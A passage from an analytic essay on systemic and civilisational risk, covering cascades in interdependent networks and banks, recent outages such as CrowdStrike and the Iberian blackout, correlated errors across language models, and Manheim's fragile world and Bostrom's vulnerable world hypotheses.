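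The cascade starts when random damage removes some parts of network A. Their partners in network B stop working, which cuts other parts of B off from the main cluster. Those parts stop working too, and so do their partners in A. The process repeats until no more parts fail, leaving either a working core in both networks or nothing working in either.

When links are random and a part has *k* of them on average within its own network, the networks collapse if the share that survives the initial damage falls below:

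- one network alone: 1/*k*
- two networks that depend on each other: about 2.46/*k*

With four links per part, a single network collapses only after losing 75 per cent of its parts, but the linked pair collapses after losing 39 per cent. The pair also collapses with much less warning. A single network shrinks gradually, and 54 per cent of its parts would still work after a 39 per cent loss. In the pair, about 31 per cent of the parts still work just before the loss reaches that threshold, and almost none do just after it.

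Mutual dependence also weakens hubs, which are parts with unusually many links. In a single network, hubs usually keep the other parts connected after random damage. But if a hub's partner in the other network has only one or two links, the hub can easily fail.

This model assumes that every part depends completely on its partner, has no reserves and stops working once it is cut off from the main cluster. *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks* (Havlin, Araújo and colleagues, 2010) illustrates the model with the blackout that hit Italy in September 2003, but its simulation simply assigned each control computer to the nearest power station. The European grid operators' investigation found that the blackout began when a Swiss power line touched a tree and other lines then overloaded.

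Weaker dependence between the networks makes the collapse less sudden. Havlin and colleagues report an abrupt collapse when 80 per cent of the parts in each network depend on the other, but a gradual one when only 10 per cent do. Emergency generators at the computer centres could reduce dependence enough to make the collapse gradual.

### When links help

Links between networks can also stop a failure. In *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependency*, Korkali, Veneman and colleagues (2014) modelled the Polish power grid, with electricity moving to other lines as physics requires. A communication network let a control centre reduce the load on strained lines. They disabled 5 per cent of the grid's 2,383 nodes at random and varied the number of links between the two networks.

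More links made the grid safer in two of the three versions, including one in which power cuts could disable communications. In the third, generators and customers lost their connection to the grid as soon as the local communication link failed, and more links made the grid more fragile. Korkali and colleagues consider this version unrealistic, because engineers try to keep a failure in one network from disabling the other. The effect of adding links depends mainly on whether equipment can keep running after losing contact with its controller.

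A moderate number of links between networks may be best for limiting large cascades. Brummitt, D'Souza and Leicht (2011), in *Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks*, modelled parts that pass their load to their neighbours when they reach capacity. When they raised the share of parts with a link to a second network from 0.05 per cent to 7.5 per cent, the chance that a cascade would hit more than half of the first network fell by 70 per cent, because the second network absorbed some of the load. With still more links the chance rose again, because more cascades could spread between the networks and the whole system carried more load.

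In this model, the owner of one network can make it safer by adding links that allow larger cascades across the whole system. This is another externality. Brummitt and colleagues also found that networks with more capacity cause larger cascades in networks with less. They suggest that this could start an arms race for capacity.

Banks face a similar choice when they lend to one another. In an invented example, ten banks can each afford to lose £5 million, and one of them fails to repay the others. The table compares lending among all ten banks with lending inside two separate groups of five.

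| Unpaid debt | All ten banks linked | Two separate groups |
|---|---|---|
| £36 million | Nine banks lose £4 million each. None fails. | Four banks lose £9 million each. All four fail. |
| £90 million | Nine banks lose £10 million each. All nine fail. | Four banks lose £22.5 million each. All four fail. |

*Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks* (Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi, 2015) proves a more general version of this result. Dense links protect banks from small shocks by sharing the loss widely. Once a shock is larger than the banks' spare cash can absorb, the same links spread it, and banks do better in separate groups with few links between the groups. An earlier version of the paper (2013) adds that banks consider how their failure would affect their immediate lenders, but not how it would affect everyone further along the chain. Banks may therefore choose links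 that are more dangerous than those that would suit the whole system.

### Four failures without an attacker

Recent failures show these routes in practice. None of the four in the table involved an attack.

| Failure | Trigger | Main route | Scale | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car pigment, March 2011 | Earthquake in Japan | Dependence on one factory | At least four large car makers used the pigment | Production restarted after 58 days |
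| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | Faulty security update | Common cause | About 8.5 million Windows computers | About 99% back within 11 days |
| Iberian blackout, April 2025 | Fast rise in voltage | Each disconnection put more strain on other generators | All of mainland Spain and Portugal | About 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain |
| Amazon cloud, October 2025 | Empty address record | Dependence, then overload | Many services that relied on data centres in Northern Virginia | About 14.5 hours for most services |

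Merck KGaA's factory at Onahama was the only one in the world that made Xirallic, a pigment that makes car paint glitter. The 2011 earthquake in Japan damaged the factory's equipment and cut off its water, according to the Government of Japan. CHEManager's *Automakers Face Paint Shortage After Japan Quake* (2011) reported that Chrysler restricted orders in ten colours and that Ford stopped taking orders for some models in black. Although the two carmakers were competitors, both relied on this factory for the pigment. The factory resumed work on 8 May, according to CHEManager's *Merck Resumes Xirallic Production in Japan* (2011).

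**The CrowdStrike update.** CrowdStrike sells security software that runs deep inside Windows, where an error can crash the whole computer. On 19 July 2024 it sent out new rules for detecting attacks. One rule checked a 21st input, but the program supplied only 20, so the computer tried to read memory it should not have and crashed. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that earlier tests had missed the mismatch because they accepted any value for the 21st input.

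CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), but many crashed computers could not download the correction, so staff had to repair them by hand. TechTarget quotes Microsoft's estimate that the update hit less than 1 per cent of Windows machines. These included computers at airlines, hospitals and government agencies, so the disruption was far larger than that share suggests. CrowdStrike had released new versions of its program in stages but sent detection rules to everyone at once to stop new attacks quickly.

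**The Iberian blackout.** The official investigation by ENTSO-E, the association of European electricity grid operators, found no single cause (*Expert Panel Final Report*, 2026). Earlier on 28 April 2025, operators had calmed swings in the flow of power, but their measures also raised the voltage. At 12:32:57 generators near Granada disconnected, and two larger groups followed within 20 seconds. Generators disconnect at high voltage to prevent damage, but many of these had been helping to hold the voltage down, so each loss pushed it higher. Spain lost its alternating-current links to France and Morocco 24 seconds after the first disconnection.

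These three groups had supplied about 2,000 megawatts, but Spain lost all of its demand, about 25,600 megawatts, according to Digital Substation, a trade publication. Automatic defences cut off customers, which helps when power is scarce but could not stop the voltage rising. Operators had equipment on standby that could have lowered the voltage, but they had to connect it by hand, which took too long.

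Some conventional generators had not controlled voltage as the rules required, and they faced no financial consequence when they failed. Stable voltage was another public good that firms had too little reason to supply. ENTSO-E's panel did not assign blame, and it also pointed to technical rules that required too little of generators.

**The Amazon outage.** Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents computing power to other companies. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes how a backup arrangement caused the first fault. Three copies of a program updated the list of internet addresses for an important database, so that updates would continue if one copy failed. One copy ran unusually slowly and replaced the current list with an old one. Another copy then deleted the old list as out of date, which left the database with no addresses.

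Engineers restored the addresses in a little over two and a half hours, but most of the disruption was still to come. A system that managed Amazon's servers had lost contact with many of them and tried to reconnect to them all at once. The attempts took so long that they expired and went back into the queue. Engineers had no established procedure for this and eventually had to limit incoming work. Later, automatic health checks wrongly classified working equipment as broken and removed it, which reduced the capacity available. Heise's *AWS Outage* reports that the messaging service Signal was down for hours.

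### What quick recovery implies

The blackout and the two computer failures left nearly all the equipment intact, so engineers mostly had to restart it. They also had help from places that still worked. Red Eléctrica (2025), which runs the Spanish grid, used the link with France to restore power to its first substation within ten minutes. By seven the next morning it was meeting 99.95 per cent of demand.

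A 16-hour outage is far below Bostrom's threshold for devastation. These cases are good evidence that failures can spread quickly without an enemy, but they are also evidence that people can repair large systems quickly. Anyone who expects a cascade to destroy civilisation has to explain what would prevent the repairs.

A local failure can spread when repairs take longer than supplies last. The pigment factory needed 58 days of repairs, but this did little harm because car buyers could choose another colour. In September 2024 Hurricane Helene flooded a factory in North Carolina that made about 60 per cent of the drip fluids used in American hospitals, and many hospitals postponed operations. The harm depended more on what the factory made and how much of it hospitals had in stock than on the size of the first shock.

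The systems needed for repairs may also fail. Grid engineers need telephones and fuel, and telephone engineers need electricity. *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk* (Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues, 2025) reviews the idea of "synchronous failure", in which crises in several systems combine. The scholars who proposed it argue that this becomes more likely as human activity grows, connections tighten and diversity declines. Arnscheidt and colleagues use the death of a tenth of humanity as a rough marker of global catastrophe. No modern infrastructure failure has come close to killing that many people, so past fast recoveries provide little evidence of how long repairs would take if power, communications and transport failed together across several continents.

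### Relying on the same few AI models

If an AI model's service goes down, all the companies that use it notice at once, and those that have prepared can switch to another developer's model. An error that different developers' models share is harder to deal with, because the service still appears to work.

*Scaling Sameness*, by Australian research organisation the Gradient Institute, describes a study of more than 350 language models. When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time. The overlap was greatest among the largest and most accurate models, and it also occurred between models from different developers.

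Shared mistakes weaken the common safeguard of having one model check another's work. Suppose a company accepts an answer only when two models agree. If both are wrong, the check catches the mistake only when their answers differ, which would happen about 40 per cent of the time at the rate in the study. If each question had four options and the models picked their wrong answers at random, the check would catch about 67 per cent of these mistakes.

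The 60 per cent figure does not measure how often two models are wrong together, so it cannot be used directly in the backup calculation. Some of the agreement may also arise because one wrong option on a question often looks more tempting than the rest. Test questions are also an imperfect guide to whether an error would spread in a hospital or a bank, where people and other software may catch it.

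Competition can push companies towards the same model even when they know about the problem. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), the computer scientists Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan modelled employers ranking job applicants. Each employer could gain by switching to a shared program that was more accurate than its own judgement. But once they all used it, they could hire worse people as a group than before, because they no longer judged applicants independently.

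### Cutting the routes

Dividing a system into modules limits how far overload can spread. When the lines between Spain and France disconnected, only a small area of southern France briefly lost power, and the rest of Europe's grid was undisturbed. However, a separate module gets less help from its neighbours, as in the two groups of banks that suffered more from the smaller loss. Adding links does not always prevent a failure either. Damian Cortinas, who chairs ENTSO-E's board, said that doubling the connections with other countries would not have prevented the blackout (*Iberian blackout first known caused by excessive voltage report says*, The Sun, Malaysia).

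Modules can also have hidden links. Amazon divides its cloud into regions so that a failure in one does not affect the others. During the October outage, however, some customers in every region could not use Redshift, a data service, because it relied on a system in Northern Virginia to verify their identities.

Circuit breakers can slow a panic by pausing trading. American stock exchanges adopted them after the crash of 1987, and in March 2020 they halted trading for 15 minutes on four days. But a halt also stops people who need to trade, and others may rush to sell if they expect one. China introduced a circuit breaker in January 2016 and suspended it within the week, after it had closed the market early on two days and seemed to speed up the selling.

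Similar devices can control machines. AWS recovered partly by limiting new requests, which meant turning some customers away. But a device that protects one part of a system can harm the whole, as happened when the Spanish generators disconnected. Load balancers share out traffic between servers, and AWS has since decided to limit how much capacity a single one can remove after failed health checks.

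Buying from diverse suppliers makes it less likely that a single event will cut off all supply, but two smaller factories usually cost more to run than one large one, and buyers have to test both products. *Merck Resumes Xirallic Production in Japan* reports that after the earthquake, Merck announced a second production site for Xirallic, in Germany. The second site protects car makers from another Japanese earthquake, but not from a problem with Merck itself.

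Software companies can get some of the same protection more cheaply by releasing updates in stages, as CrowdStrike now does with its detection rules. If the faulty update had gone first to 1 per cent of the computers it eventually crashed, it would have crashed about 85,000 of them rather than 8.5 million. The other 99 per cent would have waited longer for protection from new attacks.

A manual fallback reduces direct dependence on a system that might fail. A hospital that can return to paper records can keep treating patients while its computers are down, although more slowly. A fallback only helps if people can use it in time, and no operator could have connected the Spanish equipment by hand in 24 seconds. Keeping staff practised in the old method and their tools in working order also costs money.

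## The fragile world hypothesis: can ordinary technology bring collapse?

A hospital can go back to paper records only if it still has the forms and staff who know how to use them. As people discard older methods, they find it harder to work around a failure of the new ones. David Manheim's fragile world hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing indefinitely, the systems people depend on will become so fragile that "the possibility of a shock sufficient for complete collapse approaches certainty". The technology can be ordinary, such as farm software or a cheaper source of valves.

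The argument has six premises. Three concern individual systems:

1. In at least one critical system, such as farming, communications or transport, new technology keeps adding efficiency and removing resilience.
2. Growth never produces so much spare wealth that robustness becomes easy to afford.
3. Some weaknesses stay hidden until they cause a failure.

The other three concern collapse:

4. People cannot replace the complex systems with simpler ones.
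5. Failures are rare enough for complexity to build up beyond what people can maintain or replace.
6. Failures spread from one system to another, or strike many systems at once.

Manheim accepts that the hypothesis fails if any of premises 1 to 3 is false, and a general collapse also requires the other three. If each premise were 80 per cent likely and independent of the others, the chance that all six are true would be about 26 per cent. They are probably not independent, since hidden weaknesses also help complexity to build up, so the true figure could be higher, though it can't exceed the chance of the least likely premise.

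EA Forum's *Fragile world hypothesis/polycrises* describes a weaker version of the hypothesis, in which collapse is avoidable but rebuilding an industrial civilisation would be very difficult. Each further collapse might be harder to recover from, and the rebuilt society might have worse values.

Competition explains why firms often choose efficiency over spare capacity, which supports premise 1. Recent outages only partly support premise 6, because they spread quickly but engineers reversed most of them within hours or days. The other premises need testing, especially the claim that people could not go back.

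### Efficiency, wealth and hidden faults

Premise 1 requires only one critical system to keep losing resilience, so it is probably true. Programmers, for example, replace duplicated code with a single shared piece, which is easier to maintain, but every program that uses it then shares its faults. There are exceptions, such as computer networks that become both cheaper and more reliable by spreading work across many machines. Even if Premise 1 is true, one fragile system would bring down a civilisation only if the other systems could not function without it.

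Premise 2 is weaker. Manheim considers a future that the engineer Eric Drexler calls "Paretotopia", in which resources grow faster than demand and robustness becomes cheap. He contrasts it with the economist Robin Hanson's scenario of computer copies of human minds, which would multiply and compete until they had used up the surplus. But some governments already pay for reserves without such abundance. Finland stores at least six months' supply of grain, and China holds about half of the world's wheat stocks. Both governments worry about being cut off in a conflict, so rivalry can lead states to build up reserves as well as run them down. However, grain is easy to store, and no country maintains a second semiconductor industry in case the first fails.

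Premise 3 has good support. A serious flaw in Bash, a program on millions of computers, went unnoticed from 1989 to 2014. Manheim also cites research on consumer goods, health care and manufacturing firms, in which 12 to 13 per cent of direct suppliers depended on the same suppliers one step further back. A firm can know every company it buys from and still miss this shared dependence. Better simulation, or mathematical proof that software works as intended, might expose more of these weaknesses, but these methods would have to keep up with new systems.

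### Could farming go back?

Manheim's main example of irreversibility is farming. It once depended on a family, a blacksmith and some draft animals, and a farmer who lost a horse could often borrow a neighbour's. A modern farm may depend on satellites, microchips, remote servers and specialist mechanics, and all its neighbours depend on the same ones.

The fallbacks differ greatly in how quickly farmers could restore them:

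| What the farm loses | Fallback | How soon it could help |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite steering | Driving by eye | At once, with less precision |
| Stock-control and irrigation software | Paper records and hand-operated valves | Days or weeks, if someone has a copy of the records |
| Factory-made nitrogen fertiliser | Manure, and crops such as beans that take nitrogen from the air | A season or more, with lower yields |
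| New supplies of diesel | Stored fuel, then draft animals | Fuel lasts about a year, but breeding and training animals takes longer |
| Mains electricity, if large transformers are destroyed | Generators, while fuel lasts | New transformers take 12 to 24 months each, even with industry working |

The loss of software, which Manheim stresses most, is among the easiest to work around. Draft animals are much harder to replace. The United States had more than 25 million horses and mules around 1920, when its population was less than a third of today's. It now has about 6.6 million horses, few of which have ever pulled a plough. Even if the herd grew by 20 per cent a year, as some wild herds do, it would take more than seven years to reach the old number.

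Skills can disappear too. The United States stopped making Fogbank, a secret material for nuclear warheads, around 1989. When it needed more a decade later, few records remained and most of the experts had left. Engineers recovered the method, but it took years and tens of millions of dollars. The skills for farming without engines have survived better, since some Amish communities in North America still plough with horses and millions of farmers in Africa and Asia use animals or hand tools.

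The fuel and transformer figures in the table come from Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues (2023), in *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture*, who estimated how harvests would change if the whole world lost its electrical infrastructure. They measured how today's yields vary with fertiliser, pesticides, irrigation, machinery, climate and soil, then removed the inputs that depend on industry. Farmers would still have fuel and roughly a tenth of their usual fertiliser in the first year, but neither after that.

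| Crop | Fall in yield, first year | Fall in yield once stocks run out |
|---|---|---|
| Wheat | 37% | 48% |
| Maize | 30% | 48% |
| Rice | 32% | 35% |
| Soybeans | 15% | 42% |

North America and Oceania would lose the most, almost 48 per cent once stocks ran out, and Africa the least, about 26 per cent, because its farmers use fewer industrial inputs.

These estimates are probably optimistic about farming itself. Moersdorf and colleagues infer the effect of losing machinery from places that already farm without it, where people have the tools, animals and experience to do so. They also leave out the loss of improved seed. The model produces some odd results, such as higher rice yields without pesticides, so the exact percentages are not very reliable.

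A 45 per cent fall in harvests would not necessarily starve 45 per cent of people. Emily Cassidy and colleagues at the University of Minnesota estimated in 2013 that people eat only about 55 per cent of the world's crop calories directly. Most of the rest goes to animal feed and fuel. If people ate nearly all of the smaller harvest, they would have about as much plant food as now, though much less meat and milk. Moving that food to cities without fuel would be harder than producing enough of it.

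Cuba and North Korea went through a milder version of industrial collapse when they lost cheap Soviet fuel and fertiliser around 1991. Cubans switched from tractors to oxen. Their average food intake fell by about a third, and more than 50,000 people developed nerve damage linked to poor diet, but there was no mass famine. In North Korea, where floods and government policy made matters worse, hundreds of thousands of people died. Both countries could still get some food from abroad, which would be impossible if every country lost its industry at once.

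So a return to older farming is possible, but people would run out of stored food first. Survival would depend on repairing modern industry before the fuel ran out. That is realistic after a regional failure, when undamaged countries can send parts and grain, so Premise 4 is plausible only if the failure is nearly worldwide. Moersdorf and colleagues consider four causes of such a failure, which are nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere, solar storms, coordinated cyberattacks and an extremely deadly pandemic. None of these is an ordinary fault, although dependence on ordinary technology would make each of them worse.

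*Systemic Fragility as a Vulnerable World* (Manheim, 2018), an earlier draft of the hypothesis, describes how a repair might become impossible. Two communication systems might each need the other to start, so nobody could restart either after both had stopped. Engineers could send a working copy of the old software to each site by post, but only if the postal service did not depend on the same network. Facebook had a smaller version of this problem in October 2021, when a mistake cut off its data centres and disabled the tools its engineers would have used to fix them. The engineers had to go to the buildings in person, and the service returned after about six hours. Grid operators prepare for the same problem by keeping some power stations that can start without outside electricity.

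### How safety spending can increase dependence

Spending on safety can make a later failure worse. A firm that spends a moderate amount has fewer breakdowns, so customers come to trust its system and drop their alternatives. When the system does fail, more people depend on it.

In a hypothetical example, an outage today would cost £1 billion, and the potential damage grows until one happens. People then arrange alternatives, which brings the potential damage back down to £1 billion. Extra safety spending reduces the frequency of outages from one every 10 years to one every 50 years.

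| How potential damage grows | Outage every 10 years | Outage every 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| By £1 billion each decade | £2 billion per outage, or £200 million a year | £6 billion per outage, or £120 million a year |
| It doubles each decade | £2 billion per outage, or £200 million a year | £32 billion per outage, or £640 million a year |

Safety spending makes each outage larger in both rows, but it raises the average yearly loss only when dependence grows quickly. Even where it lowers the average loss, a rare outage might be too large to recover from.

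Fire suppression has had a similar effect. From 1935 the US Forest Service tried to put out every forest fire by ten o'clock the next morning. Dead wood and young trees built up in many dry forests that small fires had once thinned, and later fires there burned more fiercely. Flood banks can also make later floods more damaging, because they encourage people to build on the land behind them.

People can keep their fallbacks in use without waiting for a disaster, so the paradox is no reason to spend less on safety. Netflix wrote a program that switches off the company's servers at random, so its engineers have to build services that survive the loss. Airlines learn from near misses, which is partly why flying has become safer even as crashes have become too rare to learn much from. Premise 5 therefore describes a real tendency, but people can counteract it with little effort where they can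 rehearse a failure, which they cannot do for the loss of every power grid on a continent.

### What ecosystems do differently

Many ecosystems have survived fires, droughts and diseases for thousands of years without a designer. Manheim draws on the ecologist C. S. Holling to explain why technology may not share this ability. Holling distinguished two meanings of resilience. In engineering, it usually means how quickly a system returns to normal after a disturbance. In ecology, it can mean how much disturbance a system can absorb before it becomes a different kind of system.

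Holling's best-known example is the spruce budworm, a caterpillar in the forests of eastern Canada. Every few decades its population grows rapidly and it kills most of the mature fir trees. The forest looks badly unstable by the engineering measure, but it persists. Firs tend to crowd out spruce and birch between outbreaks, so the outbreaks preserve the mixture of trees.

Many species of bird eat caterpillars, and larger birds fly in from further away as the caterpillars multiply. If disease wipes out one species, others with different weaknesses can eat much of what it would have eaten. Engineers more often back up a machine with a second copy, which has the same design faults.

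Manheim doubts that markets supply the variety that engineers leave out. Rival firms try different methods, but firms are merging and many rivals buy from the same suppliers. Arnscheidt and colleagues add that selection acts on parts of a system, such as individual firms, so the winning traits may not be good for the whole. This is also true in nature, where ecosystems can collapse. The ones people admire for their resilience are those that happened to last.

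Holling's measure also sets too low a standard for human societies. A fungus killed billions of American chestnut trees in the first half of the twentieth century, and oaks filled most of the gaps, so the forest survived. A country that lost half its people and kept its institutions would also count as resilient by this measure. But unlike forests, people can see some dangers coming and redesign a system before it fails.

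### What "approaches certainty" requires

Collapse can become almost certain over a long enough time even if the world grows no more fragile. Suppose the annual chance of collapse stays at 0.1 per cent. The chance of surviving 1,000 years is then 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or 37 per cent, so the chance of collapse is 63 per cent. Over 10,000 years, the chance of collapse is more than 99.99 per cent.

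If the hazard falls quickly enough, collapse may never happen. In every row of the table, the hazard starts at 0.1 per cent a year and changes at the end of each century.

| Yearly hazard | Collapse within 300 years | Within 1,000 years | Ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halves each century | 16% | 18% | 18% |
| Stays the same | 26% | 63% | Certain |
| Doubles each century | 50% | Almost certain | Certain |

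If the hazard halves each century, the yearly risks add up to about 20 per cent over all future time, which leaves an 82 per cent chance of surviving for ever. In general, collapse is certain if the yearly hazards add up to infinity and avoidable if their sum is finite.

The word "certainty" therefore adds little to the hypothesis, whose distinctive claim is that fragility raises the hazard, or at least stops it from falling. Manheim's 2018 wording is more useful because it includes the testable prediction that ever-smaller shocks will be able to cause complete collapse.

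History gives almost no direct evidence about the hazard. Industrial civilisation has lasted about 200 years without a global collapse. If the hazard had been 1.5 per cent a year throughout, there would have been only a 5 per cent chance of such a record, so anything higher is unlikely. But the record fits a hazard of 1 per cent, 0.1 per cent or almost nothing, and it can't show whether the hazard is rising. Researchers would have to follow the trend indirectly, for example by recording:

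- how much harm shocks of similar size cause from one decade to the next
- how long repairs take compared with how long stocks last
- how many power stations, water works and hospitals can run or restart without outside help
- how often rival suppliers depend on the same company, design or software.

If harm from similar shocks rose while fallbacks disappeared, the case for the hypothesis would be much stronger.

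### Signs of growing fragility

Arnscheidt and colleagues identify three trends that could make a global catastrophe more likely or more severe: closer connections, less diversity and greater dependence on advanced technology. As with the linked banks, connections absorb small shocks but can spread large ones. Food trade makes up for a bad harvest in one country, but the world relies on a few grains and a few large exporters.

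The review also describes "latent risk", which does no harm until circumstances change. For example, if governments cooled the planet by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere, a later collapse could stop the spraying and cause rapid warming. The loss of simpler technology is another latent risk, because nobody notices it while the newer technology works. The review makes a good case that these mechanisms exist, but it contains no new data and does not estimate how much they have raised the chance of a catastrophe.

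The political scientist Thomas Homer-Dixon and others use the word "polycrisis" for crises in several global systems that make one another worse. In their account, slow stresses weaken a system until a sudden trigger tips it into crisis. Sri Lanka's crisis in 2022 fits this description. The pandemic had ended most tourism, a ban on imported fertiliser had cut harvests, and the war in Ukraine then raised the price of fuel. The government ran out of foreign currency and defaulted on its debts, and the president fled. Loans from India and later the International Monetary Fund helped the country recover, but such help would be scarce if most countries were in the same position.

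The Cascade Institute's *Global Systemic Stresses* (2025) lists 14 slow stresses, including climate change, with indicators for each. The indicators would show whether these stresses are growing, but a society can also become better at coping with them. It is also unclear whether crises increasingly coincide. Records from 175 countries show that disasters, conflicts and economic crises increasingly struck the same country in the same year between 1970 and 2000. After that the increase stopped, and in most regions such coincidences became rarer. Better reporting may explain part of the earlier rise, and the records count events regardless of severity.

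Some historical evidence supports the idea that complexity can become a burden. In *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988), the anthropologist Joseph Tainter argued that societies solve problems by adding officials, soldiers, specialists and public works. Early additions bring large benefits for the resources they use, but later ones bring less and less, until a society uses so much to maintain itself that it has little left for a new emergency. His examples include the western Roman Empire, whose rulers raised taxes and cut the silver in their coins to pay for a larger army and administration. Some historians give more weight to invasions in explaining the empire's fall.

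In Tainter's account, people can see the rising cost of the state and may even gain when it falls, because they stop paying for it. Manheim is concerned instead with hidden weaknesses and lost alternatives, for which Roman Britain is a better example. The archaeologist Bryan Ward-Perkins points out that Britons had come to buy good pottery from specialists. When the Roman economy failed in the early fifth century, the potter's wheel disappeared from Britain for more than 200 years. In some respects, people had simpler goods than their ancestors had owned before the Romans came.

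Even this collapse was regional, and the eastern half of the empire lasted another thousand years. Tainter thought a modern country could no longer collapse alone, because its neighbours would take it over or support it. He expected any future collapse to be global.

### Falling deaths, substitutes and survivors

Ordinary shocks have become much less deadly. Floods, droughts, storms and earthquakes killed roughly half a million people a year in the 1920s and about a tenth as many in the 2010s, although the world's population had nearly quadrupled. In Bangladesh, a cyclone killed at least 300,000 people in 1970, and one of similar strength killed about 3,400 in 2007. Early warnings, shelters and better communications account for most of the difference. One would expect the opposite trend from Manheim's 2018 wording.

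A century of falling deaths from small and medium shocks is weaker evidence against the 2020 version. Moersdorf and colleagues note that many researchers describe the food system as "robust, yet fragile", meaning that it copes better with small shocks and worse with very large ones. The fall in deaths is compatible with that description. But a theory that predicts improvement until the final disaster is hard to test, so its supporters need other evidence that the danger is growing.

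People have also been good at finding substitutes. Japan's conquests in 1942 cut the United States off from about 90 per cent of its natural rubber supply. American factories raised their output of synthetic rubber from under 10,000 tons in 1941 to more than 700,000 in 1944. After Russia invaded Ukraine, the European Union cut Russia's share of its gas imports from about 45 per cent in 2021 to about 15 per cent in 2023, at great expense but without running out of gas.

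Premise 4 leaves out this kind of escape. Making synthetic rubber takes a chemical industry, so it is more complex than tapping trees, yet it solved the problem. People need a replacement that works, whether or not it is simpler. Manheim could answer that each such replacement adds to the complexity everyone depends on, and that all these substitutes came from industries that were still running.

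Collapse also falls well short of extinction. Manheim concedes in the 2018 draft that some self-sufficient group would plausibly survive even a near-complete loss of food supplies. He worries that desperate neighbours would find such groups and fight over what they had. Such fighting could make the death toll far worse, but raiders without fuel seem unlikely to reach every farming valley and island.

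Nobody has a reliable estimate of whether survivors could rebuild an industrial society. The Black Death killed between a third and a half of Europe's people in the fourteenth century, and most governments, trades and universities carried on, but the survivors did not depend on factories. Arnscheidt and colleagues point out that most of the easily reached coal and oil would be gone, but metals would be easier to get because people could salvage them from ruined cities. Even if the chance of recovering from each collapse were 90 per cent, the chance of recovering from ten in a row would be 35 per cent.

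### Many moderate harms from AI

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh applies a similar idea to artificial intelligence in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024). Most accounts of extinction or permanent ruin from AI involve one decisive event, such as a takeover by a system far more capable than people. Kasirzadeh proposes an "accumulative" alternative, in which many smaller harms wear down a society's resilience until some event triggers a collapse from which the society can't recover.

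Her example is a story set in 2040. Convincing fakes have made it hard for people to agree on facts, and criminals can get into critical networks through household devices. Governments watch their citizens closely, which provokes resistance and then more surveillance. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack blacks out power grids on three continents. Markets crash, and people riot because they no longer trust official information. Governments are busy with their own emergencies and fail to help one another. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

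This differs from gradual disempowerment, in which people could lose their influence while the economy and the power supply kept working. In Kasirzadeh's story, the earlier harms matter because they weaken the response to the blackout. A society with more trust and savings might have restored power and shared out food. If this argument is right, reducing fraud, surveillance or job losses today could also make extinction less likely, so people who worry about those harms have a reason to work with people who worry about extinction.

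The catastrophe in the story is only partly unintended, because a deliberate attack triggers it. The attack is also so large that it might cause a disaster even in a healthy society, so it is hard to tell how much the earlier harms contribute. In a more revealing example, a blackout like the one in Spain and Portugal would lead to lasting ruin because AI had already damaged trust, work and government.

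Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without wiping out humanity or ending its prospects. She replies that the modern world is far more connected, as the rapid spread of COVID-19 and its economic effects showed. But the pandemic is better evidence that shocks spread quickly than that their effects are irreversible, since world output fell by about 3 per cent in 2020 and grew by about 6 per cent in 2021.

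A second objection is that nobody could predict how so many harms would combine. She answers by calling for separate bodies to monitor different sectors and share their findings, much as financial regulators watch for risks to the whole banking system. She doesn't specify how much accumulated damage would be too much. Until someone does, a regulator could count AI-related frauds, outages and lost jobs for years without knowing whether society was close to collapse or merely worse off.

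## How this differs from the vulnerable world hypothesis

Manheim presented the fragile world hypothesis as an addition to Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, and grey ones are mixed blessings or do moderate harm. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided drawing one through luck rather than careful policy. People can't put a ball back, because they can't un-invent a technology.

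His main illustration is a world in which anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, a piece of metal and some glass. A real bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, but the physicist Leo Szilard didn't know that when he thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. If bombs had been easy to make, Szilard could hardly have persuaded other physicists to keep quiet without telling them the secret. A government could have closed its physics departments, but scientists abroad would have found the same method, and nobody could have collected all the world's glass.

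The hypothesis is worded more carefully than the urn suggests. It is that if technological development continues, people will at some point attain "a set of capabilities" that makes the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world moves far enough away from its "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features:

- **Limited preventive policing.** Governments cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from breaking the law, even when more than 99 per cent of people strongly oppose what they are doing.
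- **Limited global governance.** No institution can reliably make states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
- **Diverse motives.** Many people and governments act largely out of self-interest, and a few people would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the "apocalyptic residual".

Bostrom considers the hypothesis an open question and does not try to prove it, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

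### Four types of vulnerability

| Type | Bostrom's example | How the disaster happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Easy nukes | Mass destruction becomes so easy that the few people who want it can cause it. |
| 2a | Safe first strike | A few powerful governments can cause devastation and have strong reasons to do so. |
| 2b | Worse global warming | A great many people gain from doing slight damage, and the damage adds up. |
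| 0 | Surprising strangelets | People use a technology that seems safe but has a hidden danger. |

A weapon can be harder to make and still count as a Type 1 vulnerability if each use does more damage. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive, but if the same team could make a germ that killed billions, one success would be enough to devastate civilization.

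In the third example, the climate is several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide than it really is, so temperatures rise by 15 or 20°C rather than about 3°C. In the last, a physics experiment sets off a process that turns all the ordinary matter on the planet into "strange matter". Physicists consider the chance of this negligible, but their analysis could contain a mistake.

### Malice is not the difference

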